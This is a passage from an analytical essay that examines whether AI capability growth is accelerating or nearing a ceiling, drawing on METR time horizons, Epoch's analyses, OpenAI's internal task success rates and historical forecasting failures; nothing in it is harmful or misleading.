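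Epoch did this for four measures: its own index of many benchmarks, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index of maths tests, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate.

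Epoch agrees with Ge and colleagues that reasoning explains much of the recent growth. But Epoch draws its future course as a straight line with no end, while Ge and colleagues draw it as an S-curve.

Epoch's test could not have found a ceiling, however, because none of the eight curves has one. Only two of them can slow down, by switching to a gentler straight line. The test could therefore have detected that kind of slowdown, but it found a steeper line instead. This is good evidence that METR's curve had not started to bend downward by early 2026. Testing for a ceiling ahead would require adding S-curves to the candidates, and the LessWrong results suggest that S-curves would be hard to rule out.

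The date of the speedup is clearer than its size. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that Epoch's index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizons 40% faster in October 2024.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its trend best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained models for these conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a break in the trend. Steady progress on this measure does not indicate a ceiling.

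The three accelerating measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, but it warns that the index behind this finding also covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast.

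### Success on real research work

AI companies have started to publish how often their models succeed at the work their own researchers give them, and the results are far less impressive than the benchmark horizons. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, has emphasised this gap the most. In September he set out a sceptic's view of self-improving AI (Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*). Two months later he called the well-known charts "badly misleading" about both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving (Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*).

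The figures for OpenAI come from sessions in which its researchers use coding agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. But in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person stepped in at least once.

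OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November update, reports that from March to October the success rate of agents working on their own rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Naam compares horizons at 80% success instead of 50%. He converts scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons and gets 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times his estimate for Google's, so the internal horizons would be about 12 and 9 minutes respectively. He takes the Google estimate from the documentation of the company's Gemini 4 Argon model.

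Part of this gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam uses the same model on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The benchmark side is also converted rather than measured directly, and 26.7 hours is in the range where METR doesn't trust even its direct results.

A large gap between horizons on METR's benchmark and on real research work isn't evidence that the curve is bending. If the real-work horizon were always one thirty-third of METR's, its line on a logarithmic chart would run parallel to METR's, about five doublings lower. With a doubling every four months, it would trail the benchmark by about 20 months but grow just as fast. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

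OpenAI's published success rates suggest that this slow growth depends on choosing 80% as the success threshold. The table applies METR's original formula for success and task length to the two groups of tasks, and assumes typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
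| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's benchmark trend, but the 80% horizon hardly moved. The agents improved a little more on long tasks than on short ones, so their success rate came to depend less on task length. This widened the gap between the two horizons, because tasks then had to be much shorter to raise the success rate from 50% to 80%.

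These horizons are rough because the curve is based on only two groups and the 80% values lie far outside the task lengths used to fit it, though the implied 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The success rates are better evidence of whether the agents are improving because they need no extrapolation, and they roughly doubled or nearly tripled in seven months.

When tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, an estimate of the 80% horizon depends heavily on how those differences are treated. The LessWrong reanalysis puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random. METR's figure is about 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR agreed that the horizon should be calculated for random tasks, yet his model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading AIs.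 He suspected that the LessWrong model had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

Work at OpenAI varies in difficulty. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. For broader categories of work, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports August to October success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

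With differences this large, a change in what researchers delegate can change the average success rate even if the agents stay the same. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were code for running models, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring fell to a quarter of the tasks, the rate would be 39%. OpenAI's September report describes a shift of roughly this kind, towards longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length corrects for the increase in length, but not for a shift to harder tasks of the same length.

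The bias could also make progress look faster than it is, if researchers learn which tasks agents do well and give them more of those. OpenAI warns that the mix of delegated tasks may have changed as models improved, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

A ceiling is the least likely explanation for Naam's slow series. The success rates have doubled and are still below 50%, so they aren't levelling off. There may be a practical ceiling higher up, since some requests are probably too vague or impossible. If such requests made up more than a fifth of the tasks at every length, no agent could have an 80% horizon, and the measure would stay at zero even as success on the remaining tasks rose.

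Slower growth in reliability is a more serious possibility. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that reliability has been the main weakness of generative AI. But he notes that METR's chart for 80% success has the same general shape as the one for 50%, only much lower. Requiring a higher success rate therefore lowers the curve on METR's tasks without bending it. If the gap at OpenAI really is widening, the cause must be something that METR's tasks leave out, or the changing mix of work.

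OpenAI's models haven't slowed on broader tests. iXBT reports that they have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index. Epoch itself estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI could distinguish improvements in its agents from changes in the work they are given by keeping a sample of the tasks its researchers delegated in March and running every new model on it.

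## Arguments about AI that use the word asymptote

Ge and colleagues fitted a curve and gave a date for its inflection point. Many other claims about ceilings in AI rest on a short general argument, supported by one chart or no data. Six of these arguments are common, and most leave out a premise that would be hard to defend.

### "Every exponential becomes an S-curve"

Exponential growth always ends eventually, because whatever is growing runs out of something it needs. Some people conclude from this that AI capabilities, which have grown exponentially on some measures, will soon level off. That conclusion also requires the ceiling to be close to the current level, and people who use the argument seldom say where they think the ceiling is.

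Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in *Demis Hassabis on what's next after his Nobel Prize* (Albergotti, 2025) that the whole debate is about whether AI is still on an exponential or a sigmoid, and that very few things in nature stay exponential for ever. He said his company was still getting substantial gains, and he did not conclude that AI was about to level off.

The argument would be useful if it gave even a rough location for the ceiling. If a quantity doubles every four months, it grows tenfold in about 13 months, so a ceiling ten times as high delays the slowdown by about 13 months. A ceiling a million times above the current level would start to slow growth within seven years. Someone who predicts a slowdown by the mid-2030s could therefore be right even if the ceiling is far above today's level, though AI would have changed enormously by then.

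Scott Alexander attacks the argument in his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, the one that discusses the airspeed record. He accepts that every exponential ends, but objects that the end needn't come just when somebody is analysing the trend. Besides the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted, he cites forecasts of birth rates and solar power that predicted a bend too early.

The United Nations regularly projects each country's fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have at current birth rates. Do the Math's *Whiff After Whiff* (2024) compares the projections published between 2010 and 2019 with the actual rates. South Korea's rate fell from 1.22 to 0.91 over those years, while successive projections showed it recovering. Most of the countries in the comparison are there because their rates had fallen the most, which would make almost any forecaster look bad. But it also includes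 India, China and the United States because of their size, and their rates also fell faster than the UN expected.

Alexander describes UN forecasters as feeling that a decline has gone too far. Their method is more formal than that. According to Pelletier (2021), in *A sensitivity analysis of the projected median fertility trajectories*, a UN technical paper, the projections have since 2010 come from a statistical model that combines each country's history with the experience of other countries. Pelletier plots every country's rate in 2015–2020, x, against its projected rate in 2095–2100, y, and fits the line

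y = 0.12x + 1.51.

On this line, a country with 1.1 children per woman is projected to rise to about 1.6 by the end of the century, and a country with 5 to fall to about 2.1. A commenter on the blog who has studied high-fertility countries says that fertility in most of them fell less in the past decade than the UN had anticipated. The UN's mistake was therefore to expect unusual countries to follow the historical pattern, which is a broader error than expecting declines to flatten too early.

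The UN has since adjusted its forecasts and now expects Italy, Japan and South Korea to keep very low birth rates for years, because the expected recovery "keeps failing to happen" in some places, according to The Economist's *The UN revises down its population forecasts*. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that a 2026 study by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick found falling long-term fertility trends in 219 of 236 countries and territories, with no clear sign of levelling off. A fertility rate can't fall below zero, but knowing that doesn't help predict when the decline will slow.

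The solar forecasts come from the International Energy Agency's (IEA) yearly *World Energy Outlook*. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how successive editions updated the latest figure for new installations and then held it roughly constant for the years ahead. Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by Greenpeace, says that the 2002 to 2010 editions projected 1 to 5 gigawatts of new solar power for 2015, when the actual figure was 50. The 2018 edition projected that yearly installations would fall to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

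If yearly installations stay constant, total capacity still rises in a straight line, so the IEA did not forecast a ceiling on solar capacity, though it was wrong about the growth rate. The IEA also says that these scenarios are not forecasts, because they only work out where current policies lead. That is a fair defence, since a conditional claim is not refuted when its condition fails, but anyone who used the scenarios as forecasts would have been wrong by a factor of ten or more. The problem was specific to renewables. A later study of the editions from 1993 to 2022, summarised by pv magazine, found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate.

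Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often a slowdown happens when predicted. Someone arguing the opposite could list processor clock speeds and the airspeed record, where extending the trend would have given badly wrong forecasts. His cases do show that expert forecasters with good data can keep predicting a slowdown for many years before it happens.

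### A default forecast for an unexplained trend

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what causes it. For people who treat AI as a complete mystery, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's Law, the expectation that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The rule follows from one assumption. Let a be the trend's age and T its total lifespan, and suppose that we are observing it at a random moment, so that a/T is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t more years if T is greater than a + t, which means that a/T is less than a/(a + t). The probability of that is simply a/(a + t). Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is then

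1 − 7/9 = 22%.

He describes the seven further years as both an average and a median, but they can't be both. Under the formula above, seven years is the median, and the average is infinite because of the small chance of very long lifespans. For the average to be seven years, long lifespans must be rarer. Squaring the survival probability makes them rare enough, but it also nearly doubles the chance of an early end.

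| Trend ends within | If the median is 7 more years | If the average is 7 more years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13% | 23% |
| 2 years | 22% | 40% |
| 7 years | 50% | 75% |
| 14 years | 67% | 89% |

The answer also depends on when the trend began. Alexander says to count from the last time it changed shape. For METR's time horizons, Epoch AI puts that change in October 2024, 19 months before his essay. Counting from then, the chance of another change within two years is 56%. That change could be a slowdown or another acceleration like the last one, so neither 56% nor 22% is the probability of a slowdown.

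A more serious objection is that the rule gives different answers if we measure age in something other than years. Suppose we measure the trend's age by the total training compute used so far, which grows fourfold a year if Epoch AI's estimate holds. The rule then gives the trend an even chance of ending before that total doubles, which takes six months. In two years the total would grow 16-fold, so the chance that the trend ends by then would be 1 − 1/16, or 94%. A person who knows nothing about AI has no reason to prefer the answer based on years to the one based on compute.

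The rule also implies that a trend becomes less likely to end soon as it gets older, which is wrong for anything that wears out or uses up its supplies. A 90-year-old is unlikely to live to 180, and the growth of AI uses up money, electricity and text. People also don't observe a boom at a random moment, because they start asking how long it will last once it has become large.

Alexander offers the rule only to people who reject detailed models of AI progress, and he reasonably asks anyone who predicts a ceiling what will cause it. But his 22% figure depends on too many arbitrary choices to be a useful default for people who have no answer.

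### "Returns are diminishing, so there is a ceiling"

According to Futurism's *Long Way to The Top*, Bill Gates told a German newspaper in 2023 that scalable AI had "reached a plateau". The best model's time horizon was about four minutes then and about 12 hours by February 2026.

The investor Marc Andreessen said on a podcast in November 2024 that AI models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", as the Observer (2024) reported. His evidence was that GPT-3.5 had been far ahead of its rivals two years earlier, whereas six models were now about equal. But a leader's advantage also shrinks when all the models are still improving and the rivals are improving faster. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024.

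In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, Marcus writes only about what could happen "if we are approaching a plateau". In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport draws on the launch of GPT-5, a model he found slightly better than earlier ones for some uses and worse for others.

All of this could be evidence that gains are shrinking, but it doesn't establish a ceiling, because shrinking gains can add up to a total that grows without limit, as the logarithm does. Whether there is a ceiling depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If successive tenfold increases in compute add 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points, halving each time, the total never exceeds 20. If the nth increase instead adds 10/n points, giving 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5, the gains also shrink towards zero, but the total passes 20 at the fourth step and eventually passes every other level. The first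 two gains are the same in both cases, so an observer couldn't distinguish the cases from those gains alone.

The version without a ceiling still has a practical limit. It takes 83 tenfold increases to pass 50 points, and nobody could pay for even a quarter of them. So the argument is much stronger if it concludes that further gains will soon cost more than they are worth. Diminishing returns alone don't establish that either, because it also depends on the value of each gain.

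Hassabis makes this reply in Google DeepMind's *The future of intelligence*, a December 2025 podcast. He says people who hear of diminishing returns think that progress must be "either exponential or asymptotic", although there is "a lot of room between those two regimes". He places current AI between the two and says the gains in Gemini 3 were well worth the investment. He has a commercial interest in that judgement, but the logic is sound.

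He uses "asymptotic" to mean that there are no more returns, a common but misleading use of the word. A logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling has an asymptote and can still grow tenfold.

### "There is no bend yet, so there is no ceiling"

The opposite mistake is to treat steady growth as proof that nothing limits it. In 2024, when many people were asking whether AI had hit a wall, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a conference that nothing he had seen "leads me to expect that things will slow down". Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley* also quotes him saying he didn't think there was "any barrier". This was a good forecast for the next two years. But early growth reveals little about a ceiling, so it could not have shown that there was no barrier further ahead.

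On a logistic curve, steady growth sets a minimum distance to the ceiling. The growth rate is r(1 − P/K), where P is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate far below the ceiling, so growth has slowed by 10% when P reaches a tenth of K. If analysts would have noticed a slowdown that large and haven't, the ceiling must be more than ten times the current level. The table shows how much time this guarantees for a quantity that doubles every four months when far below its ceiling.

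| Smallest slowdown that analysts would notice | Minimum distance to the ceiling | Minimum time to the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times the current level | 8 months |
| 10% | 10 times | 13 months |
| 1% | 100 times | 27 months |

The 20% row is the most realistic for METR's time horizons. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* puts the doubling time at 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, so the growth rate is uncertain by about 16% either way. That rate is an average over the whole period, and a recent slowdown would be harder to detect. So even if the curve is logistic, the absence of a visible bend rules out an inflection point only for well under a year ahead. If growth slows suddenly, as it did for processor clock speeds, the absence of a bend doesn't rule out even an immediate slowdown.

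Steady growth can't justify confidence about the following decade. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025), the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini argued for very wide error bars in both directions. He wrote that he would not be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they only became cheaper and somewhat better.

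### "Human performance is the asymptote"

Language models learn to predict text that people wrote. If a system that imitates people can't do better than the people it imitates, AI will level off at human performance. This argument is better than the last three in that it includes both a predicted level and a cause.

A model that imitates people can do better than they do. Suppose that on every question in an exam, 70% of experts give the right answer and the rest make various mistakes. A model that learns this pattern perfectly scores 70% if it answers like a randomly chosen expert, and 100% if it always gives the most common answer. Its training data do impose a ceiling if the experts share a mistake. If most of them instead gave the same wrong answer to a tenth of the questions, a model that always gives the most common answer would score 90%.

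Besides training models to imitate people, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn from successes that no person has had. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to play Go partly from human games, while its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and became stronger. In the podcast from Google DeepMind, Hassabis says that today's language models are still more like AlphaGo, because they start from human knowledge. He sees their unreliability as the main problem and doesn't think the limits of human knowledge are holding them back at the moment. He expects the next step, a system that discovers knowledge for itself as AlphaZero did, to be harder.

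GPT-6 Astra's solutions to two of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős are evidence against the idea that AI can't go beyond human knowledge. Both problems were still open in August 2026, so the solutions could not have been in the model's training data unless somebody had found them without announcing it. They show that a model trained on human text can produce proofs that people had not, but not that it is better than the best mathematicians, who might have solved the same problems if they had tried.

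The argument is more plausible for work that only people can judge. If the training signal is a human rating, a model learns to produce what raters approve of, and they may not recognise an answer that is better than their own. METR found in November 2026 that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even here, the ceiling might come from the test, because when human experts write the answer key, a model loses points for being right where they are wrong.

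### "The curve is about to go vertical"

An exponential has no "knee" where it suddenly turns upwards, although people often say it does. Moving along the curve by s years multiplies every value by the same number, since e^(r(t + s)) = e^(rs) · e^(rt). A chart of the next ten years therefore has the same shape as a chart of the last ten, with larger numbers on the vertical axis. An exponential also has no vertical asymptote, because its value is finite on every date.

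The hyperbola y = C/(T − t) has a vertical asymptote at the date T. Its growth rate is 1/(T − t), which equals y/C, so the growth rate rises in proportion to y. The quantity doubles whenever the time left until T halves. If T is eight years away, the next doubling takes four years, the second takes two and the third takes one. Infinitely many doublings fit into the eight years. AI could in principle grow like this for a while if AI systems did the research that improves AI, and each improvement sped up the next.

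The best-known hyperbolic forecast concerns human population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula in the journal *Science* that fitted estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

In the formula, world population becomes infinite in November 2026. The formula worked well for decades, giving 5.0 billion people for 1990, when the actual number was about 5.3 billion. For the middle of 2024 it gives 76 billion, while the UN (2024) put the population at 8.2 billion. Birth rates had fallen, and a larger population no longer meant faster growth. The UN now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Two thousand years of data and thirty years of successful forecasts were not enough to establish that population growth had a vertical asymptote.

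The evidence for a vertical asymptote in AI is much weaker, and METR's time horizons don't determine a date for it. One reason is that an analyst can raise the hyperbola's denominator to a power k, as in C/(T − t)^k, and different powers give very different values for the date T, even though every curve in the table takes four months for its next doubling.

| Power, k | Time until the curve becomes vertical | Length of a doubling four years earlier |
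|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 28 months |
| 5 | 2.6 years | 10 months |
| 10 | 5.0 years | 7 months |
| 20 | 9.8 years | 6 months |

METR's doubling time fell from about seven months to about four, which looks like the row for k = 10. But Epoch AI's two straight lines predicted the horizons best, and neither line ever becomes vertical. A single acceleration is poor evidence that growth will keep accelerating.

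A time horizon could also become infinite without a dramatic change in the AI. In METR's formula, the logarithm of the horizon is α/β, where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β shrinks to zero while the AI succeeds at more than half the tasks, the horizon goes to infinity. The AI might then succeed 60% of the time on tasks of any length, which would be impressive but far from unlimited ability.

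### "Only the last few per cent remain"

Further progress can still matter when a model scores 99%, even though it can gain at most one more point. Going from 99% to 99.9% cuts failures tenfold, so a service that handles a million requests a day would have 1,000 failures instead of 10,000.

The gain is just as large for long jobs. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a job with ln 0.5/ln p steps has an even chance of success, which is about 69 steps at 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Each improvement moves accuracy toward its ceiling by a smaller amount but makes the jobs that the model can complete about ten times longer, and their length has no ceiling. An AI's progress could therefore level off on a chart of accuracy while growing exponentially on a chart of time horizons.

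In a discussion among readers of Astral Codex Ten, one suggested that GPT-5 could moderate the blog's comments if it agreed with Alexander's decisions more than 95% of the time. Another replied that one mistake in twenty was far too many and that the job needed "multiple 9s of reliability". At a 5% error rate, someone who posts 20 comments has a 64% chance of at least one wrong decision.

The calculation for long jobs assumes that failures are independent. If a model always fails at the same 1% of steps and only those, it can complete a job of any length that avoids them, and its average accuracy is little help in identifying such jobs. The last few per cent of questions that a model gets wrong may also be faulty, in which case a higher score would not show that it is more capable.

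Improvements are hard to measure when a model is already right almost every time. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 successes in a row. On a test with 500 questions, a model that is right 99.9% of the time would usually miss one question or none, and a less reliable model could easily get the same score by luck.

### "Asymptotic" in computer science

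Computer scientists use "asymptotic" to describe how an algorithm behaves on very large inputs, and the word doesn't imply a ceiling. If a program takes 3n² + 100n steps to process n items, its running time is asymptotically quadratic, because the 100n term becomes negligible next to 3n² as n grows. The running time still grows without limit, so it has no horizontal asymptote.

An "asymptotically faster" algorithm isn't always faster in practice. For n items, a program that takes 100n steps beats one that takes n² steps only when n is greater than 100. A report that a new training method has better asymptotic behaviour could mean that it scales better to large inputs or that its success rate levels off at a higher value, and the reader has to find out which.

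### How to state a ceiling so that it can be tested

A testable claim about a ceiling needs a quantity, a level, a variable, conditions and a date. For example, a sceptic could say that no AI system will solve more than 20 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős before 2029 on the standard budget of $300 per problem, however much compute its developer uses for training.

The quantity is the number of problems solved, and a computer can check the proofs. The variable is training compute, so the sceptic can't later excuse a failed prediction by saying developers spent more than expected. The budget is a condition, because a model might solve more problems with $30,000 for each. The sceptic should add that a problem counts only if nobody had published a solution before the model's training data ended. Otherwise a model could pass 20 by remembering other people's proofs. With that condition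 added, a 21st solution would disprove the claim.

If the limit holds until 2029, the strength of that evidence depends on how much training compute grew in the meantime. If compute hardly grew, the claim would not have been properly tested, and the result would look the same if progress had merely stalled. The sceptic could set a minimum increase in advance, such as a hundredfold, but developers would have to publish their figures for anyone to check it.

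The level must also be one that the sceptic's opponents expect to be reached. If someone who sees no ceiling also expects fewer than 20 solutions by 2029, the result can't support one view over the other. Both should write down the number they expect for each year, to show when their forecasts first differ by more than a few lucky solutions could explain.
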